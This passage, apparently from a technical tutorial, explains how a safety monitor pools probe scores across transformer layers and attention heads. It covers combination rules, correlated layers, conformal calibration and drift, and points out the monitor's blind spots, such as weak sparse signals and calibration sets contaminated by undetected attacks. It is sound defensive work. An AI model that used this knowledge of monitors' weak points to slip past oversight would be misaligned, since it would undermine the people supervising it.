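| 0.6 | 16 | 1.18 | 1.37 |
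| 0.7 | 8 | 1.67 | 1.68 |
| 0.75 | about 6 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2.55 | 2.55 |

So even where the maximum is not optimal, it isn't far behind.

### Where the two formulas come from

The maximum detects the signal if the highest shifted score exceeds the highest benign one. The highest score among the $K^{1-\beta}$ shifted components is about $\mu + \sqrt{2(1-\beta)\ln K}$, and the highest among the benign ones is about $\sqrt{2\ln K}$. Dividing both by $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ gives the condition $\sqrt r + \sqrt{1-\beta} > 1$, which is the second formula.

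A better rule for less rare signals counts how many components exceed a lower threshold. Write the threshold as $\sqrt{2q\ln K}$. Ignoring slowly changing factors, about $K^{1-q}$ benign components exceed it, and chance moves that number by about $K^{(1-q)/2}$. The shifted components add about $K^{1-\beta-(\sqrt q-\sqrt r)^2}$. The ratio of the added count to the noise is $K$ raised to the power

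$$\frac{1+q}{2} - \beta - \left(\sqrt q - \sqrt r\right)^2.$$

The signal can be detected when this power is positive. If $4r \le 1$, the best choice is $q = 4r$, which makes the power $r - (\beta - \tfrac12)$ and gives the first formula. For stronger shifts, the best choice is $q = 1$, which is again the test based on the maximum.

Since $q = 4r$ puts the threshold at $2\mu$, the best place to count is at twice the shift, which most shifted components don't reach. Donoho and Jin found this surprising. It happens because benign scores become rare faster than shifted ones as the threshold rises.

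### Why a sum works when more than $\sqrt K$ components shift

Below $\beta = 1/2$, more than $\sqrt K$ components shift, and Stouffer's sum rises by

$$\frac{K^{1-\beta}\mu}{\sqrt K} = K^{1/2-\beta}\mu.$$

This ratio grows with $K$ even if $\mu$ stays fixed, so the individual shifts can get smaller as the number of components increases and still be detected. *Large-Scale inference with block structure* (Kou and Walther, 2019) gives the limit for this range as $\mu = K^{\beta-1/2}$, where the ratio equals 1.

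With 1,024 heads, the dividing line between rare and common signals is 32 shifted heads. If 64 heads shift, the smallest detectable shift is 0.5 standard deviations per head, and if all of them shift, it is about 0.03.

Donoho and Jin also proved that Fisher's rule fails in the limit of large $K$ when $\beta$ is above 1/2 and $r$ is at most 1. In the earlier example with 100 components, Fisher's rule did best when ten components shifted by 2. Ten is the square root of 100, so $\beta$ for that signal is exactly 1/2, the dividing line.

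### How far to trust the formulas at 32 layers or 1,024 heads

These results hold as $K$ grows without limit, so they are only a rough guide for a real network. The formula $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ gives 3.72 for the highest of 1,024 benign scores, but the median of that highest score is 3.20. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate needs a threshold of 4.27.

The boundary is also far from sharp at this size. Take 16 heads, each shifted by 1.18, exactly at the limit. The best counting threshold is about 2.35, which some 9.5 heads exceed on a benign input, give or take three. The signal adds about two more. A standard bound shows that no rule can do much with this. If each head shifts with probability $\varepsilon$, the detection rate at false-positive rate $\alpha$ is at most

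$$\alpha + \sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \left(1+\varepsilon^2\left(e^{\mu^2}-1\right)\right)^K - 1.$$

The bound is below 12% when $\varepsilon = 1/64$, $\mu = 1.18$ and $\alpha = 1\%$, even for a rule designed with knowledge of $\varepsilon$ and $\mu$. The maximum reaches a detection rate of 90% only when the shift in each of the 16 heads is about 3.2.

Donoho and Jin warn that detection near the boundary can require an enormous number of components. They calculated an example on the detectable side, with $\beta = 1/2$ and $r = 0.05$. With ten billion components, the best count rises 2.29 standard deviations above its benign average, which is less than the 2.50 that their rule's benign scores typically reach.

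A harmful input may make the affected components' scores more variable as well as higher. Cai and Wu quote a formula for this case. It gives a limit of 0.83 for 16 heads when the shifted scores have a variance of 1.5, compared with 1.18 when the variance is 1. Cai and Wu also show that when the shifts differ in size, the largest ones determine the limit.

Donoho and Jin also worked out the boundary for double-exponential noise, which has much longer tails than a bell curve. If 16 heads carry the signal, the smallest detectable shift is then about 1.0 standard deviations, but a test that uses only the maximum score requires a shift of 2.9.

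Affected components are much easier to detect if they are next to each other. Kou and Walther show that a rule that scans all runs of neighbouring scores can find a single block of 16 at a shift of about 0.72. Such a scan could use the natural order of layers. Heads within a layer have no natural order, but a monitor can still add up the scores in each layer and then look for the highest total.

### Higher criticism

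The counting rule needs a threshold, and the best threshold depends on the unknown shift, so *higher criticism* tries every threshold. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey. In 1976 he told his students about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, although chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

Tukey's remedy was to test the count itself. If no component carries a signal, the number of p-values below a level $\alpha$ follows a binomial distribution with mean $K\alpha$ and variance $K\alpha(1-\alpha)$. Standardising the count gives a z-score for the whole collection, which is −0.43 in the psychologist's case.

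Donoho and Jin take the largest such z-score over all levels up to some limit, usually 1/2. The count changes only at the observed p-values, so it is enough to sort them as $p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)} \le \dots$ and compute

$$HC^* = \max_{1\le i\le K/2} \frac{\sqrt K\left(i/K - p_{(i)}\right)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\left(1-p_{(i)}\right)}}.$$

They proved that this rule reaches the detection boundary for every $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1. Kou and Walther note that it is also optimal when $\beta$ is below 1/2. So in theory, one can use this rule instead of choosing between the sum and the maximum.

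Higher criticism works much less well at strict false-positive rates. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015), a review of the method, reports simulations with 1,000 components in which the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is 10.08. A single p-value below about one in 100,000 is enough to reach that score, and 0.96% of benign inputs have one, so the smallest p-value alone accounts for nearly all the false alarms allowed. To reach the same score through weaker evidence, 42 components would need p-values below 1%, compared with the 10 expected by chance. At this setting, higher criticism adds little to taking the maximum.

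Donoho and Jin recommend a variant, $HC^+$, that skips every $p_{(i)}$ below $1/K$. Its 1% threshold is only 3.95, so with 1,024 heads it raises the alarm when 23 p-values fall below 1%, or 79 below 5%. Its serious drawback for a safety monitor is that it almost never raises the alarm when only one head is suspicious, however strong the signal, because it skips that head's p-value and counts the head only as one extra p-value below every higher level.

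### The Berk-Jones statistic

Higher criticism gives too much weight to the smallest p-values because it treats a count as if it followed a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when the expected count is far below 1. The *Berk-Jones statistic* uses the binomial distribution directly. For each $i$, it compares two explanations of seeing $i$ out of $K$ p-values at or below $p_{(i)}$. In the first, the true rate is $p_{(i)}$, as it would be for a benign input. In the second, the true rate is $i/K$, the share actually observed. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio measures how much better the second explanation fits, and the statistic is the largest value:

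$$BJ = \max_{\substack{i\le K/2 \\ p_{(i)} < i/K}} \left[\, i\ln\frac{i/K}{p_{(i)}} + (K-i)\ln\frac{1-i/K}{1-p_{(i)}} \,\right].$$

Two benign inputs, each tested on $K = 1{,}024$ independent heads, show the difference. On the first, the smallest p-value is $0.01/K$, or about one in 100,000. A p-value that small appears on 1% of benign inputs. On the second, 23 heads have p-values below 1%, which happens on about one benign input in 2,600. Higher criticism scores the first input at 9.9 and the second at about 4.0, so it ranks the far more common event as more suspicious. Berk-Jones scores them at 3.6 and 5.9, which puts them in the right order.

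The Berk-Jones statistic reaches the same detection boundary, but Donoho and Jin (2004) preferred higher criticism because its score grows faster with $K$ in part of the detectable region. Kou and Walther say that Berk-Jones seems to do better at realistic sizes, and the example above supports them. The 2015 review also describes an average likelihood ratio, proposed by Walther, which adds up weighted likelihood ratios for all $i$ instead of keeping only the largest. It compares favourably with both higher criticism and Berk-Jones in finite samples.

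Some anomaly detectors for neural networks use Berk-Jones to scan activations for unusual groups.

### The Cauchy combination

The next two rules average a transformed version of the p-values, and a few very small p-values dominate the average. Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, use

$$T = \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K \tan\bigl((0.5-p_i)\pi\bigr), \qquad p = \frac12 - \frac{\arctan T}{\pi}.$$

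The tangent turns a benign p-value into a draw from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with tails so long that it has no mean. An average of independent Cauchy draws has the same distribution as a single draw, and if all the p-values are identical, the average is that single draw. The formula for $p$ is therefore exact for both independent and perfectly correlated components. Liu and Xie proved that for any other correlation, the formula becomes accurate as the false-positive rate gets smaller, provided that each pair of scores follows a two-dimensional normal distribution. Long, Li and colleagues (2021) relaxed that condition in *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures*.

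For a small $p_i$, the tangent is close to $1/(\pi p_i)$. With 100 components and a 1% false-positive rate, $T$ has to exceed 31.8. A single component can push it that high with a p-value of about 0.0001, which is almost exactly the Bonferroni threshold. As expected, Liu and Xie's proof that the rule is optimal covers only $\beta$ above 3/4, where the maximum is also optimal. Long and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, the rule is at least as powerful as the maximum when $K$ grows without limit.

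Liu and Xie also compared four rules in simulations with 20, 40 or 60 components, of which 5% to 20% carried a signal. Berk-Jones did best when the signal was not very sparse and the correlation was weak. Berk-Jones and higher criticism lost a lot of power as correlation increased, but the Cauchy rule did not. In a search through 15,279 genes, the Cauchy rule took about ten seconds, while the other three took nearly 12 days because they needed random reshuffling to get valid p-values. The difference in speed matters less for a monitor, because its developer sets the threshold once and then reuses it.

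The rule can fail in a monitor because a p-value near 1 gives a huge negative term, just as a p-value near 0 gives a huge positive one. Liu and Xie derive their theory for two-sided p-values, where a value near 1 means a score close to average. With one-sided p-values, one unusually harmless-looking head can cancel a strong warning from another. Estimating p-values by counting calibration inputs makes this worse. If every calibration input scores at least as high as the new one, the estimate is exactly 1 and the tangent becomes minus infinity. With 200 calibration inputs and 1,024 independent heads, that happens for at least one head on 99% of benign inputs, so the alarm would hardly ever go off. The developer has to cap the p-values below 1.

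### The harmonic mean p-value and the dispute over it

Wilson (2019), in *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests*, avoids large negative terms by averaging the inverse p-values directly:

$$\mathring p = \frac{K}{\sum_{i=1}^K 1/p_i}.$$

Every term in the sum is at least 1, so a reassuring score can't cancel an alarming one. When $\mathring p$ is very small, it is approximately a valid p-value. Wilson's table corrects the approximation with slightly lower thresholds. For a 1% false-positive rate, $\mathring p$ must be at most 0.0092 with 100 components and 0.0090 with 1,000.

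The harmonic mean rule sums the reciprocals of the p-values, so one p-value of 0.0001 contributes as much as a hundred p-values of 0.01. In Fisher's sum, the hundred would contribute 50 times as much as the one. The harmonic mean is therefore much closer to taking the minimum p-value than to Fisher's rule. Wilson later placed all three in one family of generalised means, with the minimum p-value at one end, then the harmonic mean, then the geometric mean, which is equivalent to Fisher's rule.

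In the original paper, Wilson described the method as robust to positive dependence between p-values. Goeman, Rosenblatt and Nichols disputed this in a letter, constructing a form of dependence under which a test designed for a 5% false-positive rate had a rate of 9%. In a reply, *Trade-offs in Model Averaging Using Multilevel Tests* (2019), Wilson accepted the 9% figure but denied that it revealed an error, arguing that the robustness holds as the false-positive rate approaches zero. Wilson conceded that the original paper hadn't qualified the claim sufficiently. Wilson rejected all four errors that the critics alleged, but corrected two others.

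Those two corrections concern searches for the particular group of tests responsible for a result, so they don't affect an alarm that pools all components once. The objection about dependence does affect such an alarm, and the critics are right in practice, because a theorem about the limit doesn't help an operator who allows for 5% false alarms and gets 9%. The Bonferroni rule stayed within its allowed rate under the same dependence. The problem may be mild in other data. *Haplotype based testing for a better understanding of the selective architecture*, a genetics paper, acknowledges the criticism, but its simulations showed no large violations. A monitor's developer can also set the threshold from the calibration set instead of Wilson's table.

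### Running a mean and a maximum together

The hedge from the 100-component example splits the false-positive budget equally between the mean and the maximum. With 1,024 independent heads and a total budget of 1%, this raises the threshold for Stouffer's sum from 2.33 to 2.58 and the threshold for the maximum from 4.27 to 4.42. To be detected 90% of the time, a diffuse signal has to be about 7% stronger than it would with the mean alone, and a signal in a single head has to be about 3% stronger than it would with the maximum alone.

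These are the approximate detection rates for three signals:

| Rule | One head up by 5 | 16 heads up by 2.5 | All heads up by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 14% | 81% |
| Maximum | 77% | 47% | 2% |
| Fisher | 3% | 46% | 72% |
| Mean and maximum, half the budget each | 72% | 42% | 74% |

Fisher's rule does about as well as the maximum on the 16 heads, although theory predicts that it fails on signals this sparse when $K$ is large. A thousand components is still too few for that prediction to hold.

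Higher criticism ($HC^+$) should do best on the 16 heads, and it does beat the hedge there, though the theory doesn't predict a wide margin. Looking only at p-values below 0.3%, it needs ten heads where chance produces three, and it finds them 48% of the time. Checking other levels raises that rate somewhat. On the single strong head it almost always fails, for the reason given above. It is also weak on the diffuse signal, where the excess count averages at most 2.6 standard deviations and the threshold is 3.95. The rule has to guard against chance at every level it tries, which reduces detection more here than splitting the budget in two.

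For independent heads at a 1% false-positive rate, the hedge is therefore the safer choice unless the developer expects signals of intermediate rarity. In that case, Berk-Jones is a better adaptive rule to try than higher criticism, because it avoids the worst faults of higher criticism.

Another way to merge two rules is to combine their p-values instead of splitting the budget equally. *Incorporating genetic similarity of auxiliary samples into eGene identification* describes three tests that each do best under different conditions, and merges their p-values with the harmonic mean because nobody knows in advance which test will be best. The same method would work for a mean and a maximum. If both give a p-value of 0.8%, the half-budget hedge raises no alarm because neither is below 0.5%, but their harmonic mean is 0.8%, which raises the alarm because it is below the full 1% budget.

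## Correlated layers and the setting of the threshold

Most of the thresholds calculated so far assume that the components are independent on benign inputs. In a transformer the components are correlated, and for rules that sum scores, even a small correlation makes the calculated threshold badly wrong.

### Why the scores rise and fall together

Suppose a monitor has a probe on every layer to detect requests about chemical weapons. If a student asks a harmless homework question about nerve agents and the probe on layer 15 gives it a high score because of the topic, the probes on layers 14 and 16 probably will too. All the scores come from one input, so an unusual topic, language or format can raise many of them at once. Magesh and colleagues describe the p-values in their image detector as highly dependent for this reason.

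The residual stream adds to the problem, because much of what a probe reads at layer 16 was already there at layer 15. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the stream of Llama 3.1 8B twice per layer on 1,000 text samples. They correlated each of its 4,096 dimensions, across samples, with the same dimension at the next recording point. The correlations started above 0.8 in the earliest layers and increased with depth.

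Other papers compare whole activation vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports similarities above 95% between some neighbouring late layers. This is weaker evidence, because a transformer's activation vectors tend to point in similar directions whatever the input. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) attributes its values near 1 to that tendency. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) subtracts the average vector before comparing and still finds that neighbouring layers are similar, more so in larger models.

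A monitor may instead score what each layer adds to the stream. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's additions in five of seven model families, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Each layer has its own probe, so opposite additions don't have to produce opposite scores, and the developer needs to measure the correlation between the scores directly. Haroush and colleagues did so for two image classifiers and found strong correlations between neighbouring layers, especially near the end of the network. In ResNet34 the correlation faded quickly with distance, but in DenseNet it extended to distant layers.

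### What a correlation of 0.3 does

Take the 100 components again, with a 1% false-positive budget, and let every pair of scores have a correlation of 0.3. Scores like these arise if each one mixes a shared part $g$ with a private part $e_i$, all independent and standard normal:

$$z_i = \sqrt{0.3}\,g + \sqrt{0.7}\,e_i .$$

Averaging cancels most of the private noise but none of the shared noise. With pairwise correlation $\rho$, the variance of Stouffer's sum is

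$$1 + (K-1)\rho = 1 + 99 \times 0.3 = 30.7,$$

so its standard deviation is 5.54 instead of 1. The old threshold of 2.33 is now only 0.42 standard deviations above the benign average, and about 34% of benign inputs exceed it.

Raising the threshold to $2.33 \times 5.54 = 12.9$ brings the false-positive rate back to 1%. But the diffuse signal still moves the sum by 5, which is only 0.90 standard deviations, so the detection rate is $\Phi(0.90 - 2.33)$, or about 8%, compared with 99.6% for independent components.

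The average of these 100 scores is as noisy as the average of

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho} = \frac{100}{30.7} \approx 3.3$$

independent ones. This *effective number of components* can never exceed $1/\rho$, so expanding the monitor from 100 components to 1,024 would leave it at 3.3. *Hyper-FSAD* (2026), a paper on finding defects in images, proves a related result for detectors that average over layers. Its guarantee can improve as layers are added, but not if their fluctuations are perfectly correlated.

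Even a correlation too small to see on a scatter plot matters when there are many components. If 1,024 heads have a pairwise correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of Stouffer's sum is 3.35, and a nominal 1% threshold produces false alarms on 24% of benign inputs.

No pooling rule can do better than 8% on the diffuse signal, because the signal raises all 100 scores equally, exactly as the shared noise does, and Stouffer's sum is still the most powerful test for it.

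Correlation barely affects the maximum rule. At its old threshold of 3.72, the false-positive rate drops from 1% to about 0.9%, because high scores now tend to occur on the same inputs. The rule still detects about 90% of the sparse signals. The 100 components therefore behave like about 90 independent ones for the maximum, but like 3.3 for the mean.

### Subtracting the shared noise

Correlation can also make a signal easier to find. If only one component shifts, the monitor can estimate the shared noise accurately from the other 99 and subtract it.

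Let $\delta$ be the list of expected shifts and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of benign scores varies together. For normal scores, the best weights for a weighted sum are $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, and the shift of that sum, measured in its own standard deviations, is

$$\sqrt{\delta^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

In the sparse case, these weights subtract 0.98 times the average of the other 99 scores from the affected component's score. This reduces the standard deviation of the benign noise from 1 to 0.84, so a shift of 5 is now 5.95 standard deviations.

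The gain is larger for a signal in many components but not all. Suppose 50 of the 100 rise by 0.5. Stouffer's sum, with its threshold corrected, detects 3% of such inputs. The best weights compare the affected half with the unaffected half and detect 76%. The detection rate is only 8% for a signal that raises all 100 by the same amount, because there is no unaffected component to compare with.

These weights require the developer to know which components the signal will affect. A simpler method, which doesn't need this knowledge, subtracts the input's average score across components from each component's score, rescales the results, and takes the maximum. In the example, this raises detection of the sparse signal from 90% to about 99%, whichever component carries it. However, it removes a perfectly uniform diffuse signal along with the shared noise, so detection of that signal drops to 1%,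 the same as chance.

### When the covariance is worth estimating

The developer has to estimate the covariance matrix from benign inputs, and it has 5,050 distinct entries for 100 components and 524,800 for 1,024. The estimated matrix has no inverse if there are fewer inputs than components, and its inverse contains large errors if there are only somewhat more.

If the scores are normal and the developer knows $\delta$ exactly, then with $n$ benign inputs, on average about $1 - K/n$ of the squared effective shift survives the estimation error. For 100 components and 200 inputs, half survives, and the effective shift in the sparse example falls from 5.95 to about 4.2. Using one component and ignoring the other 99 would give 5. With all 100 components, the developer needs about 340 inputs to match that, and 1,000 inputs give about 5.6. With 1,024 heads, matching it takes about 3,400 inputs.

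Haroush and colleagues ran into this problem in an experiment on ResNet34. Their detector measured how far an image's channel averages were from normal, which requires the covariance between channels. With one covariance matrix for all 100 image classes, it detected 23%, 88% and 90% of three kinds of unfamiliar images at a 5% false-positive rate. With a separate matrix for each class, each estimated from only 500 images, it detected none. Keeping a random quarter of the channels brought the rates back to 42%, 83% and 83%.

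A full covariance matrix is therefore worth estimating when the shared noise is strong, the developer has a good idea of which components a signal will affect, and there are at least ten benign inputs per component. The last condition is easy to meet with 32 layers. With 1,024 heads, subtracting the average is a safer start because it needs almost no estimation.

### Correcting the formula

If the developer keeps Stouffer's or Fisher's rule, they can correct the false-positive rate by including the correlation in the formula. For Stouffer's rule, Strube's method divides the sum of the scores by its actual standard deviation, which in the example means dividing the old $S$ by 5.54.

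Brown's method does the equivalent for Fisher's rule. The average of $F$ on benign inputs is still $2K$, but its variance becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(F) = 4K + 2\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{Cov}(-2\ln p_i,\,-2\ln p_j).$$

Brown replaces the original chi-squared distribution with a stretched one, $c\,\chi^2_f$, which has the same mean and variance:

$$c = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(F)}{4K}, \qquad f = \frac{8K^2}{\operatorname{Var}(F)} .$$

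For independent components, $c = 1$ and $f = 2K$, so the formula reduces to Fisher's. With a correlation of 0.3, each covariance is about 1.04, which gives $c \approx 26.8$ and $f \approx 7.5$. The 1% threshold rises from 249 to about 515. Without this correction, Fisher's rule would raise a false alarm on about 27% of benign inputs.

Brown derived the covariances for normally distributed scores. An empirical version estimates them from the data. *Uncovering Oncogenic Mechanisms of Tumor Suppressor Genes in Breast Cancer Multi-Omics Data* uses this version for studies that share the same control samples.

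Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022), in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*, tested such corrections in a simulation of 30,910 human genes. Each gene contained between 2 and 3,178 positions where people's DNA differs, and tests of nearby positions were correlated. Without correction, Fisher's and Stouffer's rules exceeded the 5% false-positive rate, sometimes by a lot. Brown's method kept to that rate on average and varied least from gene to gene, while Strube's slightly exceeded it. Brown's method has separate versions for one-sided and two-sided p-values, and using the wrong one made the results worse.

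They also tried four published estimates of the effective number of tests, all based on the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. None brought the false-positive rate of Fisher's or Stouffer's rule close enough to 5%. The 100-component example suggests why. The four estimates are between 71 and 100, which is reasonable for the maximum, but the right number for the mean is 3.3. Even the lowest estimate reduces the rate for Stouffer's rule only from 34% to 31%.

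Some rules, such as the Bonferroni rule and the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, need no information about the correlation. *p-DkNN* (2022), a detector for unfamiliar images, uses another such rule because strong dependence between layers was expected. It doubles the average of the layers' p-values, which gives a valid p-value under any dependence. This rule would suit a monitor poorly. At a 1% false-positive rate, the average p-value has to be at most 0.5%, so a single p-value of 0.6 among 100 components prevents an alarm. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) offers Wilson's harmonic mean as its alternative to Fisher's rule for dependent layers.

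### Calibrating the pooled score

The other fix is to set the threshold from the pooled scores of the benign calibration set. This requires no theory of the correlation, because those scores already include its effects. Haroush and colleagues calibrate the Fisher sum in their image detector this way.

The p-value $(k+1)/(n+1)$ from the first section, where $k$ of $n$ calibration inputs score at least as high as the new one, is a *conformal p-value*. It relies on *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the calibration inputs together with a new benign input would not change their joint distribution. Without ties, the new input is then equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores. The chance of a p-value of at most $\alpha$ is thus at most $\alpha$ for any score distribution, and ties can only lower that chance.

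The floor of $1/(n+1)$ on these p-values makes it expensive to calibrate the components separately. Suppose a monitor reads 1,024 heads and the operator allows false alarms on 0.1% of benign inputs. Bonferroni requires one head to have a p-value of at most

$$\frac{0.001}{1{,}024} \approx 0.00000098,$$

which takes at least 1,023,999 benign inputs. If the developer takes the maximum first and calibrates only that number, 999 are enough.

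A monitor that pools separate conformal p-values can fail completely if it has too few calibration inputs. Haroush and colleagues point out that when a layer has more channels than there are calibration images, its Bonferroni-corrected p-value is always 1. They also found that raising the last layer's weight in Fisher's sum from 25% to 50%, on ResNet34 with 500 images per class, cut detection on three test sets from 84–88% to zero at a 5% false-positive rate. So many images had the lowest possible p-value at the last layer that the sum could no longer separate benign images from strange ones at that false-positive rate, although AUROC was still between 0.86 and 0.90.

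*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) recommends freezing the complete scorer before calibrating it on fresh benign examples. For a pooled monitor, the scorer includes the pooling rule, the weights, and the means and standard deviations that put the components on a common scale. The developer should set all of these using inputs outside the calibration set.

### Lucky and unlucky calibration sets

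The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, but a developer draws only one set and uses its threshold for months. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* points out that an "unlucky" set can lead to too many false alarms on every later batch of inputs.

Theory gives the size of this risk for continuous scores. If $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down, the true false-positive rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) checked this on photographs of house numbers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*. They made 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each, aimed for a 10% rate and measured the true rate on the remaining images, about 520,000. The measured rates were spread around 10% very much as the formula predicts.

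These are the likely rates for a target of 0.1%:

| Calibration inputs | Alarm when the pooled score exceeds | True false-positive rate (middle 90% of sets) |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | the highest calibration score | 0.005% to 0.30% |
| 9,999 | the 10th highest | 0.054% to 0.157% |
| 99,999 | the 100th highest | 0.084% to 0.117% |

For a service with a million benign requests, the range in the first row corresponds to about 50 to 3,000 false alarms a day. So 999 inputs are enough to define a threshold, but about 10,000 is a sensible minimum for a stable one.

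Bista and colleagues saw the same instability in a classifier for malicious emails. With a target false-positive rate of 1% and 100 calibration emails, the actual rate averaged 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points across calibration sets. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation was 0.2 points.

A developer can ask for a stronger guarantee, namely 95% confidence that the true rate for this particular calibration set is within the budget. Gao gives the smallest sample that makes this possible:

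$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)},$$

which is 59 inputs for a 5% budget, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. At the minimum, the threshold has to be the highest calibration score. With 10,000 inputs and a 0.1% budget, it can be the fifth highest, so on average the alarm uses only half its budget. In one of Gao's experiments, a web-browsing agent provided only 23 independent benign cases, too few even for a 10% budget, and the procedure refused to set a threshold. Magesh and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same kind for testing components separately.

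These formulas count independent inputs. Ten thousand prompts from 50 conversations contain much less information than 10,000 prompts from different users.

Sharing one calibration set also correlates the p-values of different inputs. This matters if an operator also pools across inputs, such as all requests from one account. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* shows that when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, Fisher's rule with a nominal 5% false-positive rate has a true rate of about 20.5%.

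### When benign traffic changes

Bista and colleagues give an upper limit of $\alpha + \varepsilon$ for the false-positive rate when benign inputs no longer resemble the calibration set. Here $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance between the calibration distribution and the new benign distribution, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. If 5% of benign traffic starts coming from a new source and the rest stays the same, $\varepsilon$ is at most 5%, so with a 1% target the false-positive rate could rise to 6%.

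The actual increase in the false-positive rate may be much smaller than the limit. Bista and colleagues calibrated their classifier on legitimate Enron emails, then tested it on legitimate emails from another collection. The false-positive rate was 2.1% instead of 1%. Yet $\varepsilon$ was probably large, because the study's collections differed enough for a simple text classifier to identify an email's source with 97.7% accuracy.

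Gao found a bigger gap for an AI agent exposed to malicious instructions. The calibration set gave 95% confidence that the false-positive rate was below 8.9%, but the rate on the test cases was 18.7%. Gao calculated that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 0.2% of the time, so the test cases must have differed from the calibration cases. A low overall rate can also hide a high rate in one part of the traffic. A comparison monitor that used the visible text had a false-positive rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack.

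Pooling rules differ in which changes affect them. Suppose a new group of users writes in a way that raises all 100 scores by 0.5. This shifts the mean just as the diffuse signal does, so these users' false-positive rate is 8% instead of 1%. A change in correlation alone can also raise the mean's false-positive rate. If the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the rate goes from 1% to 2.2%, although each component's own distribution stays the same. An operator who checks the components one by one would not notice, so it is better to track the distribution of the pooled score on live traffic.

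Any update to the monitored model or the monitor requires recalibration, as does a noticeable change in benign traffic. But fresh traffic may contain unlabelled harmful inputs. With 999 calibration inputs and a 0.1% budget, one undetected attack with a very high score becomes the threshold, and the alarm will miss every attack that scores lower. With 9,999 inputs, it would take ten such attacks to have the same effect.

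### Detection still depends on the pooling rule

Calibration chooses a cut-off on the pooled score but doesn't change how inputs rank. Bista and colleagues had GPT-4o rate emails, and it used only ten different scores. Conformal calibration with a 1% target gave a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but detection was only 56%, because the next lower cut-off would have caused too many false alarms. With the same calibration method, averaging three randomly varied ratings per email produced 105 different scores, which raised detection to 73% with a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

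The same applies to pooling. After calibration on a large benign set, all four rules below have a 1% false-positive rate on the 100 correlated components, but very different detection rates:

| Rule | False-positive rate before calibration | One component up by 5 | All up by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (Stouffer) | 34% | 1% | 8% |
| Fisher | 27% | 1% | 8% |
| Maximum | 0.9% | 90% | 5% |
| Maximum after subtracting the average | not applicable | 99% | 1% |

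Compared with the independent case, the mean's advantage on the diffuse signal has shrunk to about three percentage points, while the maximum has kept nearly all of its advantage on the sparse signal. Averaging therefore helps less with strongly correlated scores than the formulas for independent components suggest.

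## What false discovery rate control does for an alarm

The pooling rules so far all test a single hypothesis, that nothing is wrong anywhere. Another branch of statistics tests many hypotheses at once, produces a list of the ones that look false, and judges a method by how much of the list is wrong. If a method flags $R$ items and $V$ of them are false alarms, its *false discovery rate* is

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right],$$

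the expected share of false alarms among everything flagged. An empty list counts as no error.

Benjamini and Hochberg published the standard way to control this rate in 1995. For $K$ components and a target rate $\alpha$, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(K)}$.
2. Find the largest $i$ for which $p_{(i)} \le \alpha i/K$.
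3. Flag the components with the $i$ smallest p-values, or none if no $i$ qualifies.

A developer can apply these steps to the components of one input or to a large batch of inputs, and modified versions handle an unending stream of inputs. The guarantee limits something different in each case.

### One input, many components

Used as an alarm, the procedure goes off when it flags at least one component. That happens when $p_{(i)} \le \alpha i/K$ for at least one $i$, which is the test that Simes proposed in 1986. Its pooled p-value is

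$$p_{\text{Simes}} = \min_{1\le i\le K} \frac{K\,p_{(i)}}{i}.$$

On a benign input, every flagged component is a false alarm, so $V/R$ is 1 whenever anything is flagged. The false discovery rate therefore equals the probability of flagging anything, which is the false-positive rate. Magesh and colleagues rely on this equality in their detector for unfamiliar images. Statisticians often prefer controlling the false discovery rate to limiting the chance of any error because it is more lenient, but the two are the same on benign inputs, so an alarm doesn't benefit from that leniency.

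With the 100 independent components and the 1% budget from before, the Simes test fires if the smallest p-value is at most 0.0001, or the second smallest is at most 0.0002, and so on up to 0.01 for the largest. The first of these thresholds is the Bonferroni threshold, so the Simes test fires whenever the maximum rule does. It rarely fires otherwise. Both detect 90% of the signals that raise one component by 5, and both detect 6% of those that raise all components by 0.5. When ten components rise by 2, the Simes test detects about 37% of signals and the maximum rule 36%.

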